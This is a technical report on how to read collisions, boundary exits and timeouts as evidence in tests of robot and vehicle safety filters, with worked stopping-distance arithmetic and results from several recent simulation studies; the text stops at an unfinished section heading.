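# Collisions, Boundary Exits and Timeouts as Evidence in Tests of Safety Filters

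## What is a safety filter, and what happens in a test run?

A safety filter is a component that checks each action proposed by the main controller of a robot or vehicle, and changes or replaces the action when it would lead to harm. The main controller, or nominal policy, carries out the task, such as driving a route or stacking blocks. In recent systems it is often a neural network that learned its behaviour from examples or by trial and error, and nobody can list in advance what such a network will do in every situation. The filter can change the network's actions without changing the network itself. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, defines the filter as an automatic process that monitors a system while it operates and modifies its intended action "in order to prevent a potential catastrophic failure". According to the review, the advantage of this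 approach is that engineers can design the filter without knowing the task, and can then train the policy without building safety into it.

Developers test a filter by running many episodes, often in simulation, and recording how each one ends. The system reaches its goal, hits something, leaves the area it should stay in, or runs out of time. How much developers can learn about the filter from these outcomes depends on what the filter does during an episode.

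### The parts of a filter

Every filter has a monitor, a fallback and an intervention rule. The monitor estimates how dangerous a proposed action is, usually as a number. The fallback is a safe manoeuvre that the filter keeps available, such as full braking. The intervention rule determines which action goes to the motors. Some monitors evaluate a ready-made function of the current state and action. Others simulate the next few seconds and check for danger.

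A cart driving straight at a wall shows all of this with school arithmetic. The cart moves at v = 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most a = 5 m/s². Under full braking the speed after t seconds is v − at, so the cart stands still after v/a = 2 seconds. In that time it covers vt − ½at². Putting in t = v/a gives the stopping distance:

v²/(2a) = 100/10 = 10 m

The filter lets the proposed action through if, one control step later, the cart would still be at least v²/(2a) from the wall, where v is its speed after that step. Otherwise, the filter brakes fully. The monitor compares the two distances, the fallback is full braking, and the intervention rule replaces the proposed action with the fallback when the distance to the wall would be too short.

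Hsu and colleagues prove a more general version of this rule for a robot exploring a static place it has not yet mapped. Their filter rejects any action after which the robot could no longer brake to a halt inside the space it already knows to be free. With this filter, a robot that starts at rest in free space stays safe indefinitely. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position and dynamics exactly, which real robots do not. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes. At 10 m/s, a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 1 m, so a practical version of the cart's rule needs a margin on top of the 10 m.

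### Failure set, recoverable states and certified set

The failure set contains the states that must never occur. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as all states s with g(s) < 0, where g is a safety margin. For the cart, g is the distance to the wall.

A system can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. A cart 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s has not hit anything, but even under full braking it will strike the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A recoverable state is one from which some admissible sequence of actions still avoids the failure. For this cart, the recoverable states are those in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2a). Recoverability depends on which actions are admissible. A cart that could also steer might swerve from 8 m, so more of its states would be recoverable. Hsu and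 colleagues call the set of all recoverable states the *maximal safe set*, and they describe a perfect filter as one that overrides an action only when the action would immediately take the system out of that set.

Perfect filters are rare because the maximal safe set is hard to compute. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical method works for systems with at most six continuous state variables, and a robot arm with seven joints has fourteen (an angle and a speed for each). Designers therefore settle for a certified set, the states in which the filter's own guarantee holds, which is usually smaller than the set of recoverable states. Suppose the cart's designers count on only 4 m/s² of braking. Their rule then requires 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a cart at that speed with 11 m left is recoverable but outside the certified set.

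It is easy to find a certified set but hard to find a useful one. A robot that never moves will never drive into anything in a static room, but it also does no useful work. The other way around the computing problem is to train a neural network as the monitor. Such monitors can work well in practice, but on their own they come with no guarantee. A filter of this kind may therefore have no certified set, so the evidence that it works has to come from tests.

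### Two ways to intervene

A switching filter passes the nominal action while the monitor's safety value stays above a threshold, and replaces it with the fallback when the value drops below. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, give the rule in one line:

executed action = nominal action if Δ(s, a) > Δ_min, otherwise the fallback action

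Here Δ is the monitor's value for state s and proposed action a. The cart's rule has this form, where Δ is the spare distance one step ahead. Recent filters with learned monitors also have this form. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares several of them on robot tasks such as grabbing, wiping and stacking blocks. Each filter uses a trained network to score the nominal action and overrides the action if the score indicates that it is unsafe.

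A projecting filter changes the action only as far as it must. It relies on a barrier function h, which is zero or positive inside the certified set and negative outside. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all available actions u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The nominal action is u_nom, and the motors receive the solution u. The constraint is the barrier condition. The function α increases with h and equals zero at h = 0, so the condition allows h to fall quickly far inside the certified set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. The system therefore cannot cross it.

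For the cart, take h as the spare distance, d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall and u is the acceleration. Then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5). With the simple choice α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, h is 10 and the limit on u is zero, so the cart may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, the limit is −2.5 m/s² at 15 m, which is half of full braking, and −5 m/s² at 10 m, which is full braking. The projecting filter begins to act at 20 m, while the switching filter does nothing until the cart is about 10 m away. Both filters keep the cart off the wall, but they would look very different in a count of interventions.

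Projection, which changes the policy's command as little as possible, can be the wrong choice near a hazard. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared what a filter can do after it intervenes. With the trigger and margin fixed, retreating from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than holding still. The strategies that stayed closest to the policy's command left considerably more hazard, with no measurable gain in task success, because a minimal correction keeps the robot's load at the edge of the danger zone instead of moving it away.

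An intervention usually means a step at which the filter makes the executed action differ from the nominal one. Some newer filters blend the nominal action with a safe one. The filter by Cao and colleagues, for example, executes (1 − λ) times the nominal action plus λ times the safe action, with λ rising from 0 to 1 as risk grows. Even a tiny λ meets that definition, so a tester has to choose how large a difference must be to count.

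### A run from start state to ending

Many current test environments follow the interface of Gymnasium, a software library for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial, error and reward. The *reset* function puts the system in its start state, and the *step* function executes one action. *Gymnasium* (2024) specifies that only *step* moves the simulation forward. Before each call to *step*, the policy proposes an action based on the current state. The filter checks this action and returns the one that *step* will execute. Testers need to log both the proposed and the executed action, because they can't detect an intervention from the executed actions alone.

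Suppose the cart starts 30.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with a control step of 0.1 seconds. (The extra half metre avoids ties in the arithmetic.) Its task is to stop at a marker 2.5 m short of the wall, but the nominal policy is defective and outputs 10 m/s at every step. The switching filter passes the first twenty actions, each of which moves the cart 1 m closer to the wall. The cart is then 10.5 m away. Another step at the same speed would leave it 9.5 m from the wall, and it needs 10 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action and brakes. Two seconds later the cart stops 0.5 m from the wall, 2 m past the marker.

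If the filter releases the brake as soon as the check passes again, the policy will creep forward and the filter will stop it repeatedly. Hsu and colleagues warn of this "chatter" near the edge of the safe set. If the filter keeps the brake on, the cart stays still until the run reaches the environment's step limit, say 200 steps. The filter has then overridden 180 of 200 actions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* defines the intervention rate as the fraction of time steps with an override, averaged over episodes. This run would contribute 90%, although the cart approached the wall only once.

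The recorded reason for the ending is the run's termination class. This report uses four:

- **Success:** the system reaches the goal. A *safe success* also requires that no safety violation happened on the way.
- **Collision:** the system hits something it should not touch.
- **Boundary exit:** the system leaves a permitted region, such as a road, a geofence (a virtual perimeter) or the simulator's arena.
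- **Timeout:** the run reaches the step limit before the goal or any terminal failure.

The cart's run with the defective policy ends in a timeout. If the cart had rolled off the side of its track, the run would have been recorded as a boundary exit.

A few runs fit none of these classes. The robot simulator mjlab can end an episode when invalid numbers appear in the physics calculation, according to mjlab's *Terminations*. Such runs should be counted separately because the fault is in the simulation.

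### Terminated and truncated

Reinforcement-learning software uses two labels for the end of a run, and they do not match the four classes. Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for the Gymnasium interface, defines both. A run has *terminated* when the system reaches an end state that belongs to the task itself. That state "can be positive or negative", such as reaching the goal or moving into lava. A run is *truncated* when a condition outside the task's own rules stops it, usually a time limit.

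The distinction exists for the sake of training. A learning algorithm estimates how much reward will follow from each state. After a terminal state nothing follows, so the estimate should be zero. After a time limit the world would have gone on, and the algorithm should still count the reward it expects from there:

- if terminated: target = reward
- otherwise: target = reward + γ × best estimated value of the next state

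The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Older versions of the interface returned a single flag, *done*, for both termination and truncation, and many programmers treated them alike. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, handled the difference correctly. The two-flag convention has since spread to new libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026). That library also resets an environment automatically when an episode ends, so the observation it returns then belongs to the next run. The cart's final position is stored in a separate field.

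The distinction between termination and truncation is a poor way to separate safe runs from unsafe ones, and it wasn't designed for that. URBAN-SIM's *Termination Conditions*, which configures a wheeled delivery-style robot in a city simulator, gives arrival and collision the same setting, so both count as terminations. Leaving the permitted area can be classed as either. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, while the driving simulator MetaDrive treats leaving the road as termination. Even a time limit can count as termination if it is part of the task, as in a game of fixed length.

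Whether an event ends the run at all is also up to the designers. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* (the rules of a public driving competition) and Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* (a navigation task from a safe-learning benchmark) make quite different choices:

| Event | MetaDrive, default | CARLA leaderboard | Safety-Gymnasium, Goal task |
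|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Run ends, terminated | Route ends | Reward, run continues |
| Collides | Run ends, terminated | Penalty, run continues | No ending listed |
| Leaves the region | Run ends, terminated | Off-road stretch earns no score; shutdown beyond 30 m from the route | No ending listed |
| Runs out of time | Run ends, truncated | Shutdown | Run ends after 1,000 steps, truncated |

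In the Safety-Gymnasium task, every run ends at the step limit, so a table of endings would contain only timeouts. On the CARLA leaderboard, a car can hit a pedestrian and still complete its route. The penalty formula divides the score by one plus the weighted number of infractions, and a pedestrian collision has weight 1.0, so a car that completes its route with that single infraction scores 50 out of 100. MetaDrive users can choose not to end a run when the car leaves the road or has most kinds of crash. Its variant for safe reinforcement learning lets a run continue after a crash with a vehicle or an object, because the developers want to study driving in extremely dangerous conditions and found that frequent endings make training too hard. The same drive, with the same crash, could therefore count as a collision in one version and a success in the other. Testers can avoid this confusion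 by logging safety violations separately from endings.

### Two claims a test may support

"The filter passed its test" can mean two things. The *system claim* is that this policy and this filter together are safe in the test conditions. The *filter claim* is that the filter makes an unsafe policy safe.

The following theorems concern the filter claim, and all of them cover even a task policy that steers toward the wall at every opportunity. Hsu and colleagues prove that a system with a correctly built filter stays out of the failure set "for all possible task policies", provided it starts in a state that the monitor accepts under the fallback. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter keeps the system in the maximal safe set for any sequence of policies that a learning algorithm produces during training, provided every episode starts inside the set. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*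 (2026) extends the guarantee, still for any task policy, to requirements about the order and timing of events.

Most test runs give more evidence about the system claim than about the filter claim. If the cart's defective policy is replaced with a competent one that starts to brake 12.5 m from the wall, the cart halts on its marker, the filter passes every action unchanged, and the log records a success. This is fair evidence that the policy and filter together are safe from this start state, but not that the filter would have stopped a worse policy, because the run would have gone the same way without the filter. A filter that never acts can pass a whole test of such runs. The run with the defective policy looks worse in a results table because it ended in a timeout, but it does provide evidence about the filter claim, since that policy would have driven into the wall at 10 m/s without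 the filter.

Such a test is still useful when there is a proof, because the proof covers only the cart in the model. If a wet floor reduces the real cart's braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², the filter still waits until the cart is 10.5 m from the wall before braking as hard as it can, and the cart hits the wall at 4 m/s.

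## What does a collision say about the filter?

A collision is the most direct evidence against a collision-avoidance filter. The theorems behind such filters cover every task policy, so a single crash from a start state that the filter accepts is a counterexample, however bad the policy was. But the theorems assume things about the brakes, the sensors and the hazards, and a crash shows only that at least one of those assumptions was false. The cart on the wet floor hit the wall because its brakes were weaker than the filter's model assumed. It would also have hit the wall if its distance sensor had failed, or if the run had started 8 m away at 10 m/s. A results table would record each of these three runs as one collision.

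Published tests often report collision rates without identifying what caused each collision. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a critical review of claims about barrier functions, added a projecting filter to a learned policy that had to move among 20 obstacles, and the collision rate fell from 19.4% to 10.8%. For the remaining collisions, the review points to constraints that conflict when the motors have limited power, and to errors that arise because the filter acts only at discrete time steps. Either problem could explain any given collision, and the two would need quite different repairs.

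A collision should count against the filter if the run began in a state the filter accepts and the robot hit something the filter was meant to avoid. Otherwise it counts only against the system as a whole, or against the test.

### The filter missed the hazard

A filter can keep a robot away only from obstacles that appear in its constraints. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with obstacles that the arm must avoid, and added obstacles that move during the run. In one of the four task groups, the unfiltered policy hit a moving obstacle in 90.0% of runs. A filter that used only the obstacle's starting position did no better, at 90.5%. Park and colleagues' filter, which located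 every object again at each step, reduced the rate to 30.5%.

If a filter includes its own perception, collisions caused by perception errors count against it, but it still helps to know whether perception or the control rule was at fault. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) separates the two by taking obstacle positions directly from the simulator, so an error in locating obstacles cannot cause a collision.

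Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, compared the two set-ups directly. Their projecting filter surrounds the arm's gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them apart from a sixth around the hazard. In a test where the hazard slides 300 mm away, the policy collided in 45.99% of runs without the filter, 22.44% with the camera-based filter, and 18.43% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator. Better perception would therefore remove about 4 of the 22 percentage points, and the rest must have other causes.

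A perception failure can also leave the average collision rate unchanged. In six of 624 runs, the language model that names the hazard for Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter picked the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead. The overall collision rate was 22.44% with the model's names and with corrected ones.

Sometimes the gap is in the filter's rules rather than in the camera image. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a warehouse where robots must keep set distances from people, from each other and from restricted zones. A filter with hand-written tables for the known robots and loads broke a required distance in 20% of runs with the original team. With unfamiliar robots, loads or combinations of the two, it did so in 89–100% of runs, mostly because a rule was missing. Whether this counts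 against the filter depends on whether its developers said it would cover those cases.

### No available action satisfied the constraints

Sometimes a projecting filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, simulated a drone on a path that runs through three obstacles. With an acceleration limit of 0.75 m/s², the filter found a solution at every step and the drone stayed clear. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the filter found no solution at 352 of about 2,200 steps, and the drone went 1.415 m past the safety boundary. In the standard test without a filter, the drone went 1.421 m past it. The boundary includes a margin of 0.45 m, so a real drone would have crashed.

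This crash counts against the filter. The drone started at rest and clear of the obstacles, so it could have avoided them by staying where it was. The filter let it approach them too fast to avoid a collision with its weak acceleration.

Constraints that are easy to satisfy individually can also conflict. Suppose two robots approach a third from opposite sides. Each constraint involving the middle robot assumes that it will use its full braking power for that pair, but it cannot accelerate in both directions at once. Wu and colleagues prove that in some states all three pairwise constraints hold, yet two of the robots will come too close whatever any of them does. A filter built from pairwise constraints accepts such states, so the resulting collision counts against it.

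Their own filter, which derives its rules from a formal description of the robots and loads, still violated a required distance in 20–70% of runs, depending on the scenario. In the four scenarios they analysed for causes, all 466 violations began within a second after a clash between constraints. Only 1.9–3.3% of all robot steps came that soon after a clash, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

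The solver's log alone does not show whether the filter worked. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) notes that general-purpose solvers do not directly distinguish a problem without a solution from a failure of the solver itself, so an "infeasible" entry may be a software fault. A solution at every step does not prove that the filter worked, either. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), removing the constraint on tyre grip left the problem solvable throughout, but the filter could then command sideways accelerations that the tyres could not deliver, and the vehicle left its learned safe set.

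### The fallback failed

When the optimisation has no solution, the filter still has to send the motors a command. Park and colleagues use an emergency stop. Rahmadiansah's filter and Agarwal and Raghunathan's both execute the nominal action, which Rahmadiansah's first cuts down to the acceleration limit. Using the nominal action amounts to switching the filter off at what may be the worst moment. A crash that follows may still have been avoidable, because a barrier condition usually demands more than is necessary to miss the obstacle. Such crashes count against the filter, and repeating the same runs with an emergency stop would show how many were due to the choice of fallback.

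A filter can also overestimate how hard a vehicle can brake. Wu and colleagues ran encounters from 91 start states in which a heavy drone flew toward a goal while a person walked straight at it. They gave the filter the braking figure of an ordinary drone, which brakes harder, and chose a setting that makes the filter act late. The heavy drone came closer to the person than the required 1 m in 48% of encounters. It never did so when the filter had the correct figure. Since nothing else changed, the wrong braking figure must have caused the violations.

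Sometimes the fallback itself causes the collision. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested a guard for simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. The guard blocks a forward step if the depth camera shows an obstacle or if the robot got stuck there before. It then turns the robot toward free space, takes one escape step and returns control to the policy. With the guard on, 49–62% of the remaining collision steps were the guard's own escape steps, when the robot hit a boundary that the depth camera could not detect.

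For one policy, Pham and colleagues replaced the guard's sensing with the simulator's own map and left the escape manoeuvre unchanged. Collision steps fell from 3.2 to 0.2 per run, so for that policy nearly all the escapes failed because the guard missed the hazard, not because it needed a better manoeuvre.

### Another agent hit the robot

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits collisions by when they happen. In its simulated city, eight vision-language models steer a delivery robot past pedestrians and traffic with no safety filter. A collision is *passive* if it happens while the model is deciding what to do, and *active* if it happens while the robot carries out an action. The researchers ran the same routes twice, once with the city frozen during each decision and once in real time.

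| Per run, densest traffic | City frozen during decisions | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Active collisions | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Passive collisions | 0 | 34.31 |
| All collisions | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Runs that reach the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that reach it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |

(The models also received different instructions about timing, so the frozen city is not the only difference.)

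About 84% of the real-time collisions were passive. A filter that only checks proposed actions could not have prevented them, because there was no action to check. They count against the system, particularly its slow decisions. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort from the default to the highest setting, active collisions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but passive ones rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

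The two labels record timing, not fault. If the robot chooses to wait for three seconds and a pedestrian walks into it, the collision is active, because waiting is an action. A collision is also active if a pedestrian bumps into the robot while it recovers from an earlier collision.

Whether a violation counts against a filter depends on what the filter was supposed to handle. In 56–68% of the violations in Wu and colleagues' simulated warehouse, the robot was not moving toward the person or machine that came too close. These violations still count against the filter, because its constraints explicitly account for people who accelerate toward a robot, up to a stated limit, and the simulated people stayed within that limit. A filter meant only to stop a robot from driving into things would not be at fault for them.

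### The hazard or the start was outside the filter's limits

Many filters cover only part of the robot. Park and colleagues' filter models only the gripper end of the arm, and they report occasional collisions with the elbow and upper arm. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with static obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper cut collisions from 31.31% to 25.19% of runs. Their filter still leaves out the elbow and upper arm.

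The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* takes its specification from a sentence and is meant to enforce only the constraints that the user names. If the user asks the robot to avoid the bowl and it knocks over a cup, the filter has still met its specification. The collision counts against the system as a whole, and it may be a good reason to choose a wider specification. A crash from an unrecoverable start shows a problem with the test, because no filter could have prevented it.

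### The definition of a collision moves the number

Even when every cause is known, the collision rate depends on what testers count as a collision. Agarwal and Raghunathan's main definition comes from the test code for AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* (2025) introduced. A run counts as a collision if the hazard is ever more than about 1 mm from where it should be (measured as the sum of the differences along three axes). This can happen without the arm touching the hazard, for instance if the arm pushes another object into it. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore made a second count of only the runs in which the simulator recorded contact between robot and hazard.

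They compared their filter with AEGIS, which guards only the gripper end, and with OSCBF, which acts on the motor torques and models the robot as a set of spheres. The figures below are averages over six conditions in which the hazard stands still, circles, moves back and forth or slides away.

| | Hazard disturbed (main definition) | Recorded contact | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
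| No filter | 65.62% | 53.85% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | 27.27% | 13.17% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

Both definitions give the same ranking but different effect sizes. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter removes 58% of collisions under the main definition and 76% if only recorded contacts count. Flagged runs include a contact 82% of the time without a filter and less than half the time with it. The remaining collisions are therefore milder on the whole, which a single collision rate cannot show. In static tests, the median disturbance in flagged runs was also lower, at 32.5 mm with the arm links guarded compared with 147.7 mm without a filter.

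The difference between Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter and AEGIS is statistically significant for collisions under the main definition, but not for safe success. Geometry may explain much of OSCBF's poor performance. Its spheres do not reach the open fingertips, and when Agarwal and Raghunathan enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of a fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm test fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, which is not significantly different from their own filter's 22.44%.

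Other tests use an even looser definition. In Wu and colleagues' warehouse, a "violation" means that a robot came closer than a required distance, and the median deepest intrusion was only 10–17% of that distance. A drone that must stay 1 m from people and comes within 85 cm has violated the rule without touching anyone. So the 20–70% of warehouse runs that contain a violation are not comparable to Agarwal and Raghunathan's 27.27%.

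### What the simulator does after contact

The same policy and the same contact can produce different logged outcomes, depending on how the simulator handles contact. Suppose the cart clips a pillar on the way to its marker. If the simulator ends a run at first contact, the log shows a collision. If the simulator blocks the cart, the cart may push against the pillar until the step limit, and the log shows a timeout. If the simulator lets the cart slide along the pillar, the cart may reach the marker, and the log shows a success.

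Pham and colleagues ran six published navigation policies on 1,839 routes, once with sliding, the common setting in their field, and once with blocking. A run succeeds if the robot decides to stop within 3 m of the goal, and it times out after 500 actions. Under sliding, 38.5–56.8% of the successful runs contained at least one contact. Switching to blocking lowered the success rate by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, depending on the policy. OmniNav, which had the highest success rate under sliding, fell from 67.5% to 31.4%.

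Switching from sliding to blocking mostly hurt runs that had involved contact. Depending on the policy, 44–91% of the runs that succeeded with contact under sliding failed under blocking, compared with 11–42% of those that succeeded without contact. Some of these failures look like slowness. Under blocking, a policy called StreamVLN timed out in 52.9% of runs, but with the guard on it timed out in 1.1%, which suggests that the usual problem was an obstacle and not a long route.

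The contact rule also changes what the guard seems to be good for. Each cell below gives the rate without the guard, then the rate with the guard. A clean success is a success without any contact.

| Policy | Success, blocking | Clean success, blocking | Success, sliding | Clean success, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 64.6% → 63.8% | 37.7% → 50.1% |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 56.9% → 56.3% | 34.0% → 45.4% |
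| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 56.0% → 56.7% | 34.4% → 42.5% |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 30.2% → 29.6% | 17.8% → 21.9% |

Under blocking, the guard raises success for every policy, mostly because it frees robots that would otherwise stay stuck. Under sliding, few robots get stuck, so success barely changes. A tester who used sliding and looked only at success would conclude that the guard does nothing, even though it removed 58–88% of collision steps. Clean success rises under both rules, so it is the more reliable measure to report.

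Sliding can also cause the collision detector to miss contact. Some navigation software infers a collision when the robot tries to move forward and stays put. A sliding robot keeps moving, so this method reported no collision in 77.7–87.6% of the runs in which the simulator recorded contact. For ETP-R1, it found contact in 6.4% of successful runs, while the simulator recorded contact in 41.7%.

Finally, a long contact can count as one collision or many. In Xu and colleagues' city, sustained contact can add to the collision count repeatedly, so 40.68 collisions per run does not mean 40 separate accidents. Pham and colleagues report both the steps spent in collision and the number of separate contacts, which can move in opposite directions. For the policy CMA under blocking, the guard cut collision steps from 299.8 to 6.3 per run but raised the number of separate contacts from 3.63 to 5.78,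 because it broke one long push against a wall into several short touches.

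## When is leaving the boundary a safety failure?

Unlike a collision, a boundary exit means only that the system crossed a line, and how serious that is depends on the line. Logs often combine three kinds of boundary. A road edge or a geofence is a real-world physical or legal limit, and keeping the system inside it may be the filter's whole purpose. The edge of the simulated arena is where the developers stopped modelling the world, and it may correspond to nothing in reality. The edge of the certified set is where the filter's guarantee ends, and a system can cross it without any visible sign.

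The cart can cross all of these boundaries. It can roll off the side of its track or reach the end of the simulated floor, where a real floor would continue. If its designers assumed weaker brakes than it has, it can also leave the certified set while its real brakes could still stop it, and a video of the run would show nothing unusual.

Simulation software does little to distinguish these cases. In mjlab, the *time_out* setting determines whether an ending counts as a failure or a truncation. If a developer sets it to true for a geofence, the training software can't tell an exit from an expired step limit. In URBAN-SIM, hitting a wall hard enough ends the run as a collision, but leaving a bounded region ends it only if the developer has enabled that check. Driving into the edge of a room can therefore end the run as a collision, end it as an exit, or not end it at all.

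### How to judge an exit

Leaving the boundary counts against a safety filter only if the boundary was one of the filter's constraints. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) tests a filter whose only constraints are the two edges of the road. The filter was paired with a deliberately undertrained policy that steers simulated small-scale cars. Without the filter, the cars hit the road boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per 30-second run on the four maps. With the filter, they never hit it. A single boundary contact would have been direct evidence against this filter, but a crash into another car would not, because the filter takes no account of other vehicles.

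For an exit to count as a safety failure, the system must also have been able to stay inside the boundary. Suppose a drone with the same speed and brakes as the cart flies straight at a geofence. It needs 10 m to stop. If the test starts it 6 m from the fence, the exit results from a fault in the test. If it starts 60 m away, the filter has 50 m in which to act before the drone must brake, and an exit counts against the filter unless something outside the filter's stated limits, such as an extreme gust, pushed the drone out.

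How much an exit matters depends on what lies beyond the boundary. Drone regulation deals with this explicitly. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), a risk-assessment method from an international group of aviation authorities, divides the surroundings of a flight into nested areas:

| Area | What it means for the drone to be there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal operation | Standard procedures |
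| Contingency volume, around the flight geography | Abnormal situation: less margin, but nobody in immediate danger | Contingency procedures to bring the drone back |
| Ground risk buffer, around the contingency volume | Loss of control | Emergency procedures; the flight should end here |
| Adjacent area, beyond the buffer | Loss of control, and the drone has flown away | Emergency procedures |

The same flight path can therefore cause a warning when it crosses one line and a failure when it crosses the next. JARUS also bases its containment requirements on how many people live in the adjacent area and whether crowds gather within 1 km of the outer limit of the contingency volume. An exit toward a stadium is worse than one toward a field, even if the drone comes down harmlessly both times.

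The widths of these areas depend on what the aircraft can do. *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, lists a fixed-wing drone's turn radius as a possible factor in the size of the contingency volume, and says its glide ratio may affect the size of the buffer. A drone that needs 10 m to stop can't stop within a contingency volume 6 m wide if it starts braking only when it enters.

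The robotaxi company Zoox has treated lane crossings that caused no collisions as a safety defect. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 62 occasions between late August and early December 2025 on which Zoox vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections. The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected changes of route. Some of the vehicles had stopped in front of an oncoming lane, where another driver might fail to notice them or react. Zoox recalled the software on all 332 vehicles. It counted only unnecessary crossings, so a tester who wants to apply the same standard has to log why the vehicle crossed the line.

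### What a pooled rate hides

Many results tables add exits and collisions together. In *OASIS*, Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled robot crossing a workspace among fixed and moving obstacles. A learned policy picks a nearby subgoal, and a controller steers toward it under barrier constraints that keep the robot away from the obstacles. Of 500 runs, 77.4% reached the goal and 3.4% timed out. The other 19.2% ended in a collision or a boundary violation, and the results table lists both as collisions.

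That 19.2% is 96 runs, and a reader can't tell how many of them involved an obstacle. The distinction matters because the barrier constraints cover only obstacles. The software keeps each subgoal inside the workspace, but no constraint keeps the robot itself there. If all 96 runs were crashes, the robot hit an obstacle in about one run in five despite the constraints. If half were exits, it hit an obstacle in about one run in ten, and the obvious next step would be to add the workspace edge to the constraints. Braking at 2.8 m/s², the robot can stop from its top speed of 1.05 m/s within 0.2 m, so it could probably have avoided many of the exits, if there were any.

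Pooling also obscures the effect of the barrier constraints. A separately trained variant with the same design but no barrier constraints had a combined rate of 30.8%, which is 58 more failures in 500 runs. The constraints may have prevented 58 crashes, or they may have prevented 80 and driven 22 robots out of the workspace as they dodged obstacles. An exit also ends the run, so any collision that might have followed is never recorded.

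Hajizadeh and colleagues pool collisions and boundary violations in the training reward as well as in the results. Both incur the same penalty, so training gives the policy no incentive to leave the workspace rather than hit an obstacle. Equal penalties make sense if the workspace ends at a wall or a staircase, but not if only the simulated floor ends there. The paper describes the two conditions as "separately recorded", so the team could probably report separate counts without rerunning the experiments.

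Reporting both versions takes one extra column. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers with no safety filter and tested them in 10,000 traffic scenes. Their abstract gives a combined rate of under 0.8% for collisions and off-road events. Their results table separates the two: 0.44% of drivers collided, 0.31% went off the road or touched its edge, and 0.14% did neither but still missed their goal.

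Of all drivers, 99.81% reached their goal and 0.14% missed it without any incident, which leaves about 0.05% who had an incident and missed the goal. At least 0.44% had an incident, so roughly nine in ten or more of those drivers still reached the goal. They could do so because the simulator lets a run continue after a collision or an exit.

When the boundary is a wall, there is a good case for counting exits as collisions. Hitting a wall can do the same damage as hitting a pillar, and a filter can treat both as obstacles. Classing wall hits as exits would leave some crashes out of the collision rate and make the robot look safer than it is. Separate counts still help developers, who may need to repair the map after a wall hit and the obstacle detector after a pillar hit.

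### Zero collisions outside the certified set

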